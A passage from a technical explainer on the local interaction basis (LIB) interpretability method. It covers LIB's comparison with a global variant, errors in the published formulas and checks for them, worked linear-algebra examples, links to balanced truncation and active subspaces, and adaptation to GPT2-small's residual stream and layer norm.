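The loss is worse if $b$ affects nothing further on. LIB then drops $b$, which leaves $q$ with no influence, so it drops $q$ too, along with any earlier direction that feeds only $q$. A basis built without the rescaling and discarding would keep all of them, because each has an effect one layer ahead. Whitening makes this error more likely because it has already scaled low-variance directions up to unit variance.

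### Influence on the next layer or on the output

The global interaction basis (GIB), as described in the experiments paper, differs from LIB only in the Jacobian. For every layer, GIB differentiates the final layer's coordinates instead of the next layer's.

The recursion formula shows how GIB and LIB differ. Let $R(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the final coordinates with respect to the next layer's whitened coordinates. GIB averages the whole product $K^T R^T R K$ over the inputs. LIB first averages the downstream part, $R^T R$, stores it as $M^{l+1}$, and uses that average for every input. It therefore treats this layer's influence on the next as unrelated, across inputs, to the next layer's influence on later layers.

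GIB and LIB can differ even on a single chain of neurons. Leaving whitening aside, suppose that one neuron affects the next with gradient 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, and that the next neuron affects the output in the same way, though not necessarily on the same half. The first neuron's average squared influence on the output is 0.5 if the two halves coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. GIB gives these values, while LIB gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ in both cases.

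Rounding aside, however, LIB never discards a direction that GIB would keep. If LIB assigns a direction exactly zero strength, every gradient from that direction leads into next-layer directions that also have zero strength, and so on to the output. GIB would therefore assign it zero too. LIB can still keep a useless direction, and the two methods can rank the directions they both keep differently.

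Bushnaq and colleagues preferred the local version partly because it takes less computation. Each row of a Jacobian takes one backward pass, which crosses a single layer for LIB and all the remaining layers for GIB. In a network of twelve equal layers, a program that treats the layers one at a time needs 12 layer-crossings to compute one row at each layer for LIB, and $12 + 11 + \dots + 1 = 78$ for GIB. A program could narrow this gap, because one backward pass from the output yields the gradients at every layer. The saving also depends on the number of rows. The photograph network has ten outputs, so GIB needs ten rows per photograph, while LIB needs up to 60 between the hidden layers.

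Even the local Jacobians take a lot of compute in a language model. For GPT2-small, Bushnaq and colleagues collected them over 500 sequences, a hundredth of the sample they used for the principal components. This took about 24 GPU-hours, even though they estimated the gradients from random combinations instead of computing all of them.

Apollo Research also chose the basis with respect to adjacent layers to simplify the interactions between them, which researchers later draw and inspect. GIB sorts directions by their effect on the output, which doesn't necessarily reduce the number of connections from one layer to the next.

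In the experiments the choice made little difference. Bushnaq and colleagues tried both versions on the modular-addition network and on TinyStories-1M and found similar graphs and similar sparsity. For one of the five modular-addition networks they counted how many connections the network needs to keep 99.9% accuracy:

| Basis | Connections needed across attention | Connections needed across the MLP |
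|---|---|---|
| LIB | 133 | 82 |
| GIB | 131 | 82 |

This is weak evidence that the two versions agree in general, because they can barely differ on that network. Its last step, from the final hidden layer to the output, is a linear map without layer normalisation. The gradients of a linear map are the same on every input, so averaging them early loses nothing. If both versions count only the token position where the network gives its answer, they should produce the same coordinates just before and just after the MLP, and the equal counts of 82 follow from the algebra. Only the coordinates before the attention layer can differ, and the counts there are 133 and 131. The similar results on TinyStories-1M are stronger evidence, because that network has eight blocks and layer normalisation.

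### Errors in the published formulas and how to catch them

Anyone who implements LIB from the two papers will meet formulas that disagree with each other. Two checks on the finished coordinates catch most of the mistakes:

- The covariance of $\hat f$ over the data must equal $\Lambda$.
- The Gram matrix of the gradients with respect to $\hat f$ must be the identity on the directions that LIB kept. One should compute it afresh by automatic differentiation, without using $V$.

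If no direction has dropped out, coordinates that pass both checks are the LIB coordinates, except that signs may differ and directions with equal strength may be mixed. Passing only one check proves little, as the example with strengths 23.47 and 1.53 shows. Here $V$ is a pure rotation, and the program computes $M$ correctly for whatever whitening it used, except in the row where the raw table replaces $M$.

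| Version | Covariance of $\hat f$ | Gradient Gram matrix in $\hat f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | $\begin{pmatrix} 23.47 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.53 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ |
| $V\Lambda^{1/2}$ in place of $\Lambda^{1/2}V$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 22.5 & -4.5 \\ -4.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 1.30 & 0.82 \\ 0.82 & 1.29 \end{pmatrix}$ |
| $V^T$ in place of $V$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 23.47 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.53 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 0.84 & 1.37 \\ 1.37 & 3.41 \end{pmatrix}$ |
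| $V$ and $\Lambda$ from $M_{\text{raw}}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 5.63 & 2.25 \\ 2.25 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$ |
| Whitening multiplies by $D^{1/2}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 11.8 & -10.9 \\ -10.9 & 13.2 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ |

**The order of $V$ and $\Lambda^{1/2}$.** The experiments paper has the correct order in its overview but reverses it to $V\Lambda^{1/2}$ at the end of its derivation. In the example, the reversed order leaves the two coordinates with a correlation of $-0.6$, which shows up immediately in the covariance check.

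The reversed order is correct in the pseudocode, which treats activations as rows, and this may be how it got into the derivation. Standard eigenvalue routines return eigenvectors as columns, which suits the row convention, but the output must be transposed before it is used in the column formula. The gradient check detects a missing transpose, but the covariance check cannot, because white data stay white under any rotation. The trial layer should have at least three dimensions, because a two-dimensional $V$ that contains a reflection equals its own transpose, so the error would have no effect.

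The pseudocode does not consistently treat activations as rows. The line that centres the Gram matrix uses $H$ as if activations were columns, while the line that assembles $C$ uses the same $H$ for rows. The pseudocode also subtracts the mean in the last column of $H$, although the eigendecomposition treats the first coordinate as the constant. Averaging each finished coordinate over the data would catch either error, because every mean except the constant's should be zero.

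In the main text of the theory paper, Bushnaq and colleagues define $M$ through gradients with respect to the raw activations, decompose it, and apply $V$ after whitening. A footnote warns that the entries of $V$ differ between the raw and whitened coordinates. A reader who misses the footnote gets the result in the fourth row of the table, where the coordinates are uncorrelated and the error shows only in the gradients.

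Text versions of the theory paper give the whitening factor as $(D^{-1/2})^+$ in the definition of the basis and as $(D^{1/2})^+$ in the discussion of invariance. The minus sign may be an artefact of file conversion, since the layer index shares the superscript with the exponent. The first form is wrong because the pseudo-inverse of an inverse square root is the square root itself, so it would multiply by the standard deviation instead of dividing by it. The example's variances of 9 and 1 would become 81 and 1 instead of 1 and 1. The quickest test is to confirm that the covariance of $\tilde f$ is the identity.

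The final scaling uses the same notation, $(D_M^{-1/2})^+$, but here it is correct when read literally, since it equals $\Lambda^{1/2}$. Changing this exponent along with the whitening exponent would introduce a new error, making the least influential coordinates the largest. The paper's appendix on linear networks gives the whitening factor as $(D^{1/2})^+$ and the scaling as $\Lambda^{1/2}$, which agrees with the experiments paper.

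That appendix also contains an error. It proves that all layers of a linear network have the same LIB coordinates, but the last line multiplies by $\Lambda^{1/2}$ instead of its pseudo-inverse. As printed, the next layer's coordinates would be $\Lambda \hat f$ instead of $\hat f$. You can check this by running one input through a small linear network and comparing the coordinates of two neighbouring layers, which should match up to sign.

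The appendix to the experiments paper describes the Jacobian in words as the derivative of layer $l$ with respect to layer $l + 1$, but its formula correctly takes the derivative of layer $l + 1$ with respect to layer $l$. A reversed Jacobian can be detected from the shape of the array when the layers differ in width, but not when both have 60 neurons. A test that always works is to raise one whitened coordinate by a small amount, run the next layer, and compare the change in $\hat f^{\,l+1}$ with the corresponding column of $J$.

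The main text describes rescaling by the singular values of the stacked Jacobian. These are $\sqrt n$ times larger than the entries of $\Lambda^{1/2}$, because $M$ is an average over the $n$ inputs and the stack is not. This factor doesn't change the ranking within a layer, but it compounds through the recursion. With 50,000 photographs, it would be about 224 in the last hidden layer and 50,000 in the one before. Duplicating every input should not change $C$, but it does when the raw singular values are used.

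**The constant coordinate.** Bushnaq and colleagues leave the constant out of the eigendecomposition of $M$, as they do for $G$. Suppose a program includes it, and the next layer computes $3 + 2\tilde f$. The gradients with respect to the constant and to $\tilde f$ are 3 and 2, so the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 6 \\ 6 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 13 and 0. Only one coordinate survives, $3 + 2\tilde f$, which fuses the constant with the feature. The remedy is the same as for $G$, with a 1 in the corner of $V$, $\Lambda$ and $D$ as well as $U$. A 0 in the corner of $\Lambda$ or $D$ would delete the constant, and the biases with it. The first row of the finished $C$ should be a 1 followed by zeros.

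The released code, *rib (LIB)*, contains four formulas for the basis. Its instructions recommend the one named "jacobian", together with squared edges, as the "most up-to-date and possibly correct version". According to the instructions, an older formula has technically wrong values of $\Lambda$ and produces stray connections, and another is self-consistent but has known counterexamples. Before comparing a new implementation with the released code, one should check that the released code is using the "jacobian" formula.

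## A worked example, and what is guaranteed when layers are linear

An example with two neurons and one output is small enough to work through both steps by hand. More generally, when layers are linear, LIB turns every connection between layers into the identity. When activations are Gaussian, the interaction strengths of the discarded coordinates bound the error from discarding them.

### Two neurons and one output

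Let two neurons have mean zero and covariance

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and let the next layer output $y = f_1$, so that it makes no use of the second neuron. With a single output, the final-layer basis is $y$ itself.

The eigenvalues of $G$ are 8, along $(1, 1)$, and 2, along $(1, -1)$. Neither is near zero, so PCA keeps both directions. Whitening divides the two principal components by $\sqrt 8$ and $\sqrt 2$, which gives

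$$a = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{4}, \qquad b = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{2}.$$

Since $2a + b = f_1$, the output is $y = 2a + b$, with gradient $(2, 1)$ on every input. Therefore

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 5 and 0. The eigenvector for 5 is $(2, 1)/\sqrt 5$. Projecting onto it and multiplying by $\sqrt 5$ gives $2a + b$, which is $f_1$. LIB returns the one neuron that matters, although neither principal component lines up with it.

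The eigenvector for 0 is $(1, -2)/\sqrt 5$, and the coordinate along it works out as

$$\frac{a - 2b}{\sqrt 5} = \frac{\sqrt 5}{4}\,(f_2 - 0.6 f_1).$$

The dropped coordinate is $f_2 - 0.6 f_1$, the part of $f_2$ that $f_1$ does not linearly predict. The coefficient is 0.6 because the covariance of $f_1$ and $f_2$ is 3 and the variance of $f_1$ is 5. The coordinate cannot be $f_2$ itself, because $f_2$ correlates with $f_1$ and LIB coordinates have to be uncorrelated.

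For the activation $(3, 1)$, $a = b = 1$. Setting the dropped coordinate to zero and translating back to neurons gives $(3, 1.8)$. The first neuron keeps its value, so $y$ is still 3, and the second takes the value predicted from the first. Keeping only the first principal component instead gives $(2, 2)$, so $y$ falls to 2. Over the whole dataset, $y = 2a + b$ has variance $4 + 1 = 5$, and dropping $b$ loses 1 of it, or 20%.

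### A second output, and what truncation costs

Now add a second output, $y_2 = 0.5 f_2$, which equals $a - b/2$. The Jacobian gains a row, and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = J^T J = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are about 5.53 and 0.72, so LIB keeps both coordinates:

$$\hat f_1 \approx 0.94 f_1 + 0.17 f_2, \qquad \hat f_2 \approx 0.33 f_1 - 0.47 f_2.$$

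A user who wants a smaller description could still drop the second coordinate. The eigenvalues add up to 6.25, which is also the total variance of the two outputs ($5 + 1.25$). For a linear layer, dropping a coordinate increases the mean squared error by exactly its eigenvalue, which here is 0.72, or 12% of the total. The table compares this error with the errors from two other ways of keeping a single coordinate. Each error is for the best linear estimate of the outputs from the coordinate kept.

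| Coordinate kept | Error in $y_1$ | Error in $y_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat f_1$ (LIB) | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| $f_1$ alone | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $a$ (PCA) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

No single linear coordinate can do better than 0.72 in total. LIB achieves this, but it loses about half the variance of the smaller output, $y_2$, while PCA loses a fifth of the variance of each output. This trade-off depends on the scale of the outputs. If the second output were $f_2$ instead of $0.5 f_2$, $M$ would be $\mathrm{diag}(8, 2)$, and LIB would give the same directions as PCA.

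Truncation should set the unwanted coordinate to zero and multiply by the inverse of the full $C$, rather than delete the corresponding row of $C$ and use the pseudo-inverse of what remains. In the example, the first method writes $\hat f_1$ back along $(0.94, 0.66)$, which includes the part of $f_2$ that varies with it. The second writes it back along $(1.03, 0.18)$, which raises the total error from 0.72 to 1.08.

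### Linear layers pass every coordinate on unchanged

Without non-linear functions, a stack of layers computes one matrix multiplication plus a constant. Bushnaq and colleagues point out in the theory paper that the sparsest description of such a network multiplies all its matrices together and then rotates the inputs and outputs to the singular directions of the product. In an appendix, they prove that LIB finds this description, using an SVD of each weight matrix and omitting the centring for simplicity. A shorter proof that includes the centring uses only the identity covariance of whitened activations.

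If $f^{l+1} = W f^l + b$, the mean activations of the two layers satisfy the same equation. Subtracting it gives $c^{l+1} = W c^l$ for the centred activations $c$, so the bias $b$ cancels.

At the final layer, LIB rotates the centred outputs to their principal components, giving coordinates $\hat y$ with diagonal covariance $D_{\text{out}}$. We assume for now that the diagonal entries of $D_{\text{out}}$ are all positive.

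In the last hidden layer, $\hat y$ is a linear function of the whitened activations, so $\hat y = A \tilde f$ for some matrix $A$. Since $\tilde f$ has identity covariance, the covariance of $\hat y$ is $A A^T$, so $A A^T = D_{\text{out}}$. The gradient of $\hat y$ with respect to $\tilde f$ is $A$ on every input, so $M = A^T A$.

The first fact means that the rows of $A$ are perpendicular to one another, with squared lengths given by $D_{\text{out}}$. Dividing each row by its length leaves a matrix $Q$ with perpendicular rows of length 1, so that $A = D_{\text{out}}^{1/2} Q$. Substituting this into the second fact gives

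$$M = Q^T D_{\text{out}}\, Q.$$

This is already an eigendecomposition. On the directions that LIB keeps, $V = Q$ and $\Lambda = D_{\text{out}}$, and the finished coordinates are

$$\hat f = \Lambda^{1/2} V \tilde f = D_{\text{out}}^{1/2}\, Q \tilde f = A \tilde f = \hat y.$$

So the last hidden layer has the same coordinates as the output on every input. The same argument applies to each earlier layer in turn, back to the input, because the next layer's coordinates again have covariance $D_{\text{out}}$ and are a linear function of the current layer's whitened activations. Every transition is the identity, and every layer has the same interaction strengths, equal to the variances of the output's principal components.

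As always with LIB, signs may differ and coordinates of equal strength may be mixed. An output direction with no variance gives a row of zeros in $A$, so the hidden layers drop it.

We can check this by extending the two-output example back one layer. Suppose an earlier layer holds uncorrelated values $x_1$ and $x_2$ with variances 4 and 1, and $f_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $f_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Then $f_1$ and $f_2$ each have variance 5, and their covariance is 3, as before. LIB's first coordinate for the earlier layer is $1.11 x_1 + 0.78 x_2$. Substituting $x_1 = (f_1 + f_2)/2$ and $x_2 = (f_1 - f_2)/2$ gives $0.94 f_1 + 0.17 f_2$, the same first coordinate as before. The strengths are again 5.53 and 0.72.

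A linear network with ten outputs therefore has at most ten LIB coordinates in each layer, whatever its width. Two layers of 60 neurons can have 3,600 connections between them in the neuron basis, but at most ten in the LIB. Truncation errors don't accumulate across layers, because the next layer would drop the same coordinates.

The theorem is a good sanity check but weak evidence that the method works on real networks. A single matrix can do everything a linear network does, so the middle layers contain no intermediate computation for the method to find.

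A single ReLU is enough to break the equalities. If $f_1$ is Gaussian with variance 5 and the next layer outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1)$, the gradient is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest. The interaction strength is then 2.5, but the variance of the output is about 1.70.

### The basis survives any invertible change of coordinates

Suppose we replace a hidden layer's activations $f$ with $Rf$, where $R$ is an invertible matrix, and the next weights $W$ with $WR^{-1}$. The proof that LIB's coordinates stay the same has three steps.

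1. The old whitened activations $\tilde f$ and the new ones $\tilde f_R$ are both linear functions of the same data, so $\tilde f_R = Q \tilde f$ for some matrix $Q$. Both have identity covariance, which forces $Q Q^T = I$. So $Q$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection.
2. Because $\tilde f = Q^T \tilde f_R$, the chain rule gives $J_R = J Q^T$, and hence $M_R = Q M Q^T$. If $M = V^T \Lambda V$, then $M_R = (V Q^T)^T \Lambda\, (V Q^T)$. The strengths are the same, and the new rotation is $V_R = V Q^T$.
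3. The finished coordinates are $\Lambda^{1/2} V_R\, \tilde f_R = \Lambda^{1/2} V Q^T Q \tilde f = \Lambda^{1/2} V \tilde f$, which are the old ones.

PCA has no such protection. Multiply $f_2$ by 10 in the one-output example and the covariance becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 30 \\ 30 & 500 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first principal component now lies almost entirely along the second neuron, which the next layer does not use. Keeping only that component loses 64% of the variance of $y$, compared with 20% before. LIB still returns $f_1$.

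The proof covers hidden layers only. LIB does not whiten the final layer, so rescaling an output changes the basis, as in the step from $0.5 f_2$ to $f_2$.

Step 2 also assumes that $M$ determines $V$, which fails when two eigenvalues are equal. Nearly equal eigenvalues also cause problems in practice, because $M$ is estimated from a sample. If the true matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(1.01, 1.00)$ and sampling error adds 0.01 off the diagonal, the computed axes rotate by about 32 degrees. The same error rotates them by only about 0.1 degrees in the two-output example, where the strengths differ by 4.8. Directions with nearly equal strengths, which superposition might produce, are therefore poorly determined even though the formula is exact.

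### The same algebra in control theory

Engineers who simulate physical systems face a similar problem. A fluid simulation may track 100,000 numbers, and they want a small model that still predicts the quantities they care about. Discarding the directions with the least variance often fails, because in some flows a small disturbance grows into a large one.

For linear systems, the standard remedy is Moore's balanced truncation algorithm. It computes a controllability Gramian, a matrix that measures how strongly the inputs excite each direction of the system's state, and an observability Gramian, which measures how strongly each direction shows up in the outputs. It then finds coordinates in which the two matrices are diagonal and equal, and drops the coordinates with small diagonal entries.

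Gradient-based reduction developed separately. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013) uses gradients to find the directions along which a function varies most, and takes the name "active subspace" from Russi's 2010 doctoral thesis. The method averages the products of pairs of partial derivatives to form the matrix $M_{\text{raw}}$ from the previous section, then keeps its leading eigenvectors. If the remaining eigenvalues are zero, the function depends on only a few linear combinations of its inputs. *Generalized bounds for active subspaces* (2019) calls such functions ridge functions.

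The basic active subspace method uses gradients but not the covariance of the inputs. With two outputs in the worked example, $M_{\text{raw}} = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.25)$, so a one-dimensional active subspace keeps only $f_1$. This gives an error of 0.80, shown in the middle row of the table.

Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient-Based Dimension Reduction of Multivariate Vector-Valued Functions*, extended the idea to functions with several outputs and to inputs with any covariance. Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, noticed that the resulting projection is the same as balanced truncation, except that the covariance of the states replaces one Gramian and the covariance of the gradients replaces the other.

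The reason is that both pairs of matrices change in the same way when the coordinates change. If $f = T f'$ for an invertible $T$, then

$$G = T\, G'\, T^T, \qquad M_{\text{raw}} = T^{-T} M'_{\text{raw}}\, T^{-1}.$$

Doubling a coordinate multiplies its variance by four and divides its mean squared gradient by four. The inner factors cancel in the product $G M_{\text{raw}}$, leaving $T (G' M'_{\text{raw}}) T^{-1}$, so the eigenvalues are the same in every coordinate system.

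These eigenvalues are LIB's interaction strengths. By the conversion formula from the previous section, $M = D^{1/2} U M_{\text{raw}} U^T D^{1/2}$, and moving the first two factors to the end of the product leaves its non-zero eigenvalues alone and gives $M_{\text{raw}} U^T D U = M_{\text{raw}} G$. So one can check the strengths without whitening anything. With two outputs,

$$G M_{\text{raw}} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0.75 \\ 3 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

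which has trace 6.25 and determinant 4, like $M$, and therefore the same eigenvalues.

LIB and balanced truncation choose the same directions and differ only in how far they stretch them. For a direction with strength $\lambda$:

| Coordinates | Variance | Mean squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Whitened and rotated | 1 | $\lambda$ |
| Balanced truncation | $\sqrt\lambda$ | $\sqrt\lambda$ |
| LIB | $\lambda$ | 1 |

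The match is closest for the global version, GIB. Otto and colleagues balance the states against gradients of the system's future outputs, as GIB balances a layer's activations against gradients of the network's output. LIB instead applies the algebra to one layer at a time. This still fits the framework of Zahm and colleagues, which allows any weighting of the outputs when measuring error. LIB uses the weighting built into the next layer's coordinates.

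Otto and colleagues also avoid building the two covariance matrices, which would have $10^{10}$ entries each for a system with 100,000 variables. They put scaled samples of the states into the columns of a matrix $X$ and samples of the gradients into the columns of $Y$, then take an SVD of $Y^T X$. The squared singular values are the strengths. The size of $Y^T X$ depends on the number of samples, so this method helps when there are fewer samples than dimensions. For GPT2-small, with 768 dimensions and millions of tokens, building $G$ and $M$ is easier.

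Two years after LIB, *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (2026) applied balancing to neural networks for a different purpose, compression. For each hidden layer, Hamadouche and Hussain combined the covariance of the activations with gradients of the network's outputs, and counted how many directions mattered on both measures. They then trained a new, smaller network with those counts as its layer widths.

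On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the total width fell from 1,024 to 277 and accuracy fell from 96.60% to 95.45%. On CIFAR-10, the dataset of photographs that Bushnaq and colleagues used, the total width fell from 4,608 to 1,339 and accuracy barely changed, from 54.45% to 54.44%. So balancing can give a usable estimate of how many directions a layer needs. These results give little evidence that the directions themselves are meaningful, because the new network learned its own directions. Hamadouche and Hussain note that the classical theory does not apply directly, because a neural network is non-linear and its inputs are data samples instead of control signals.

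### A limit on the error from discarding coordinates

Zahm and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the strengths of the discarded coordinates limit the error. In LIB's terms, let $g$ be the function from a layer's whitened activations to the next layer's LIB coordinates. Keep the $r$ strongest of the layer's own coordinates, and let $\bar g_r$ be the best prediction of $g$ from those $r$ alone. Then

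$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g - \bar g_r \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lambda_{r+1} + \lambda_{r+2} + \dots + \lambda_d,$$

where $d$ is the number of whitened coordinates. The conditions are:

- The activations are jointly Gaussian, with a covariance matrix that has no zero eigenvalues once the dead directions are gone.
- The function $g$ is continuously differentiable and has a finite mean square.
- $G$ and $M$ are exact averages over that Gaussian distribution. Estimates from a sample add an error of their own.
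- The prediction $\bar g_r$ is the average of $g$ over the dropped coordinates, with the kept ones held fixed.

The proof uses the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function of independent Gaussian variables with variance 1 by the function's mean squared gradient. For a single variable, this follows from splitting the function into uncorrelated constant, linear, quadratic and higher-degree pieces. A piece of degree $k \geq 1$ that contributes $c_k^2$ to the variance contributes $k c_k^2$ to the mean squared gradient, which is at least as much.

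We get the bound by rotating the whitened activations to LIB's axes and holding the kept coordinates fixed. Since the activations are Gaussian, uncorrelated coordinates are independent, so the dropped ones remain standard Gaussian. The inequality then bounds the variance of each component of $g$ by its mean squared gradient along the dropped directions. Averaging over the kept coordinates and summing over the components gives the sum of the dropped eigenvalues. Any other choice of $r$ linear coordinates gives a sum at least as large, so LIB's choice minimizes the bound.

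When $g$ is linear, the bound equals the squared error, which is 0.72 in the worked example. Zahm and colleagues show that for a purely quadratic function of standard Gaussian inputs, the squared error is half the bound, and minimising the bound still selects the best directions. In the ReLU example, dropping $f_1$ gives a squared error of 1.70, compared with a bound of 2.5.

A ReLU is not continuously differentiable, because its slope jumps at zero. *Dimension reduction for derivative-informed operator learning* (Luo, O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues, 2025) extends the underlying inequality to Sobolev functions, whose derivatives need to exist only in an averaged sense. These include networks with ReLUs, so the inequality still applies to them.

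The condition on $\bar g_r$ is easy to overlook because the usual experiment sets dropped coordinates to zero instead of averaging over them. The two are the same for a linear layer but can differ a lot otherwise. Suppose $g$ depends on three dropped coordinates and is a narrow bump around their mean, with height 1 and width 0.1. The bound is about 0.05. The error from averaging is well below this, since the bump is close to zero on nearly all inputs. But setting the three coordinates to zero puts every input at the top of the bump, so the mean squared error is about 1. The example is contrived, but it shows that the error in an ablation experiment can exceed the bound even when the code is correct.

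Even when all the conditions hold, the bound can rank directions badly, as Zahm and colleagues show with sums of sine waves. A small case is $g = \sin(x_1) + 0.5 \sin(4 x_2)$ with independent standard Gaussian inputs. The second wave has half the amplitude of the first but four times the frequency, so it has larger gradients even though it affects the output less. The strengths are about 0.57 for $x_1$ and 2.0 for $x_2$, so LIB would drop $x_1$ first. Dropping $x_1$ gives an error of 0.43, whereas dropping $x_2$ would give 0.125. The bound is correct, since 0.43 is below 0.57, but minimising it drops the wrong direction.

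PCA also has a guarantee, but a weaker one. If $g$ never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs, keeping the top principal components and fixing the others at their means gives an error of at most $L^2$ times the discarded variance. Zahm and colleagues prove that the sum of the eigenvalues LIB drops never exceeds this bound. In the two-output example $L = 1$, so PCA's guarantee is 2 and LIB's is 0.72, while the actual errors are 1.25 and 0.72. Zahm and colleagues warn that comparing upper bounds does not show which method does better on a given function. Luo and colleagues compared actual errors on neural networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations with Gaussian inputs. Reductions that took the function into account were accurate, while PCA of the inputs could be less accurate unless it kept many components and had many samples.

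Real activations are not Gaussian, and the first condition is the hardest to relax. Otto and colleagues let the function depend on a second input and require the state to be Gaussian only once that input is fixed. The bound then gains a factor $C$, large enough that $C$ times the overall covariance is at least the covariance with the second input fixed. Other distributions also add a factor, which is about 1.2 for a single whitened coordinate distributed uniformly over an interval. If the data fall into separate clusters, there may be no finite factor. *Gradient-based collective and structured nonlinear dimension reduction with quadratic surrogates* (2026) notes that only a weaker, weighted inequality is guaranteed for heavy-tailed data.

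For LIB, the inequality bounds the error in the next layer's coordinates. These coordinates are already weighted by their average influence on later layers, but the inequality bounds the error in the network's output only if the later layers are linear. For GIB, $g$ is the entire rest of the network, so the same inequality bounds the output error directly.

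## Adapting the steps to transformers and estimating the Jacobians

The construction so far assumes that each layer's activations depend only on the layer before. This assumption fails in a transformer such as GPT2-small, where information can bypass layers. A transformer also processes many tokens at once, which multiplies the number of derivatives in each Jacobian by about a million for a long text. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore rewrite the network as a chain and estimate the Jacobians by random sampling.

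The method has less theoretical support for transformers than for fully connected networks. In the theory paper, Bushnaq and colleagues derive most of their expressions only for fully connected networks. They state that the results extend to transformers but don't show it.

### Turning parallel paths into a chain

Each block of GPT2-small contains an attention layer and an MLP layer. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds its output back to it. Later computation therefore depends on both the layer's output and the stream as it was before that layer.

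Bushnaq and colleagues pass the whole residual stream through every module, so each module outputs both the stream and its own result. Where the network has not yet added the two together, they concatenate them into a single vector $f$ and treat it as the layer. This does not change what the network computes. In the released code, *rib (LIB)*, a class called SequentialTransformer implements this arrangement, in which each module's input is exactly the previous module's output.

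The joined vector has to be a causal cut, meaning that every path from the network's input to its output crosses it. Otherwise, LIB can drop directions that affect the output. For example, suppose the stream holds two numbers, $r$ and $q$, and an MLP computes $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(q)$ and adds it to $r$, so that the output is $r + m$. If the chain includes only the MLP's input and output, $m$ has zero gradient with respect to $r$ on every input, so LIB drops $r$. If $r$ and $q$ are independent Gaussians with variance 1, this discards about three quarters of the output's variance. If the stream is also passed through, the gradient of the output with respect to $r$ is 1 and LIB keeps $r$.

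The opposite mistake can also happen when the MLP erases $r$, so that $m = -r$ and the output $r + m$ is always zero. If the cut contains only $m$, then $m$ gets a positive interaction strength, because the output changes when $m$ changes and $r$ stays fixed. A cut with both $r$ and $m$ avoids this mistake, because the first step drops $r + m$, which never varies, and the second step drops $r - m$, which has no effect on the output.

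Joining the residual stream to a module's activations makes the vectors and both Gram matrices larger. At the hidden layer of an MLP in GPT2-small, the joined vector would contain 3,072 neuron activations and the 768 entries of the residual stream. Because the vectors are joined in the original coordinates, before the PCA, a single LIB coordinate can combine part of the stream with part of a module's output.

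### Splitting layer norm in two

GPT2-small applies layer norm before every attention and MLP layer. Layer norm subtracts the mean from the 768 numbers at each token and divides the results by their standard deviation. (It also applies learned constants, which don't matter here.) Each input affects every output through the standard deviation.

If a stream has only four numbers, $(3, 1, -1, -3)$, their mean is 0 and their variance is 5, so layer norm returns about $(1.34, 0.45, -0.45, -1.34)$. Raising the first number from 3 to 5 changes the result to about $(1.52, 0.17, -0.51, -1.18)$. All four outputs change, although only one input did. An interaction graph of this layer would therefore connect every coordinate to every other, which for 768 coordinates is 589,824 connections, and would hide that the operation is mostly a simple rescaling.

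Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this by splitting layer norm in two. The first half computes the variance and appends it to the stream. The second half divides everything else by the standard deviation, which it computes from the variance. Each of its outputs depends only on the matching input and the variance, and dividing a vector by a single number acts the same way in every basis. If the coordinates on both sides match, each half needs only about 1,536 connections, with 768 straight through and 768 into or out of the variance.

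For this to work, the variance has to stay a separate feature, so LIB leaves it out of both rotations, as it does the constant coordinate. One drawback is that the variance can correlate with the other coordinates, which means LIB no longer guarantees that all coordinates are uncorrelated.

Each attention layer or MLP takes normalised activations as input, but the network adds its output to the residual stream as it was before layer norm. The cut just before an attention layer therefore has to include both the normalised activations and the original stream. Each block has six transitions, four of which belong to the two layer norms.

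As the design intended, the layer-norm connections in the GPT2-small graph were mostly one-to-one, except that every input fed the variance feature, which fed every output. The first LIB coordinate had by far the strongest connection to the variance. That coordinate responds to whether a token is the first in its sequence, where GPT2-small has unusually large activations.

### One basis for all token positions

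A transformer produces an activation vector for every token. In the first step, LIB treats each token as a separate data point, so $G$ is an average over all positions in all sequences, and the same coordinate system applies at every position.

Pooling gives unusual positions a large influence. If the activation at the first token were 50 times as long as elsewhere, its squared length would be 2,500 times as large, and in a sequence of 1,024 tokens that position would account for about 70% of the total variance. Something like this happens in GPT2-small, which is one reason the leading coordinates there describe position instead of language.

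The second step needs more care, because attention lets the output at position $s$ depend on the input at an earlier position $t$. The Jacobian gains two position indices, and $M$, the Gram matrix of its rows, becomes

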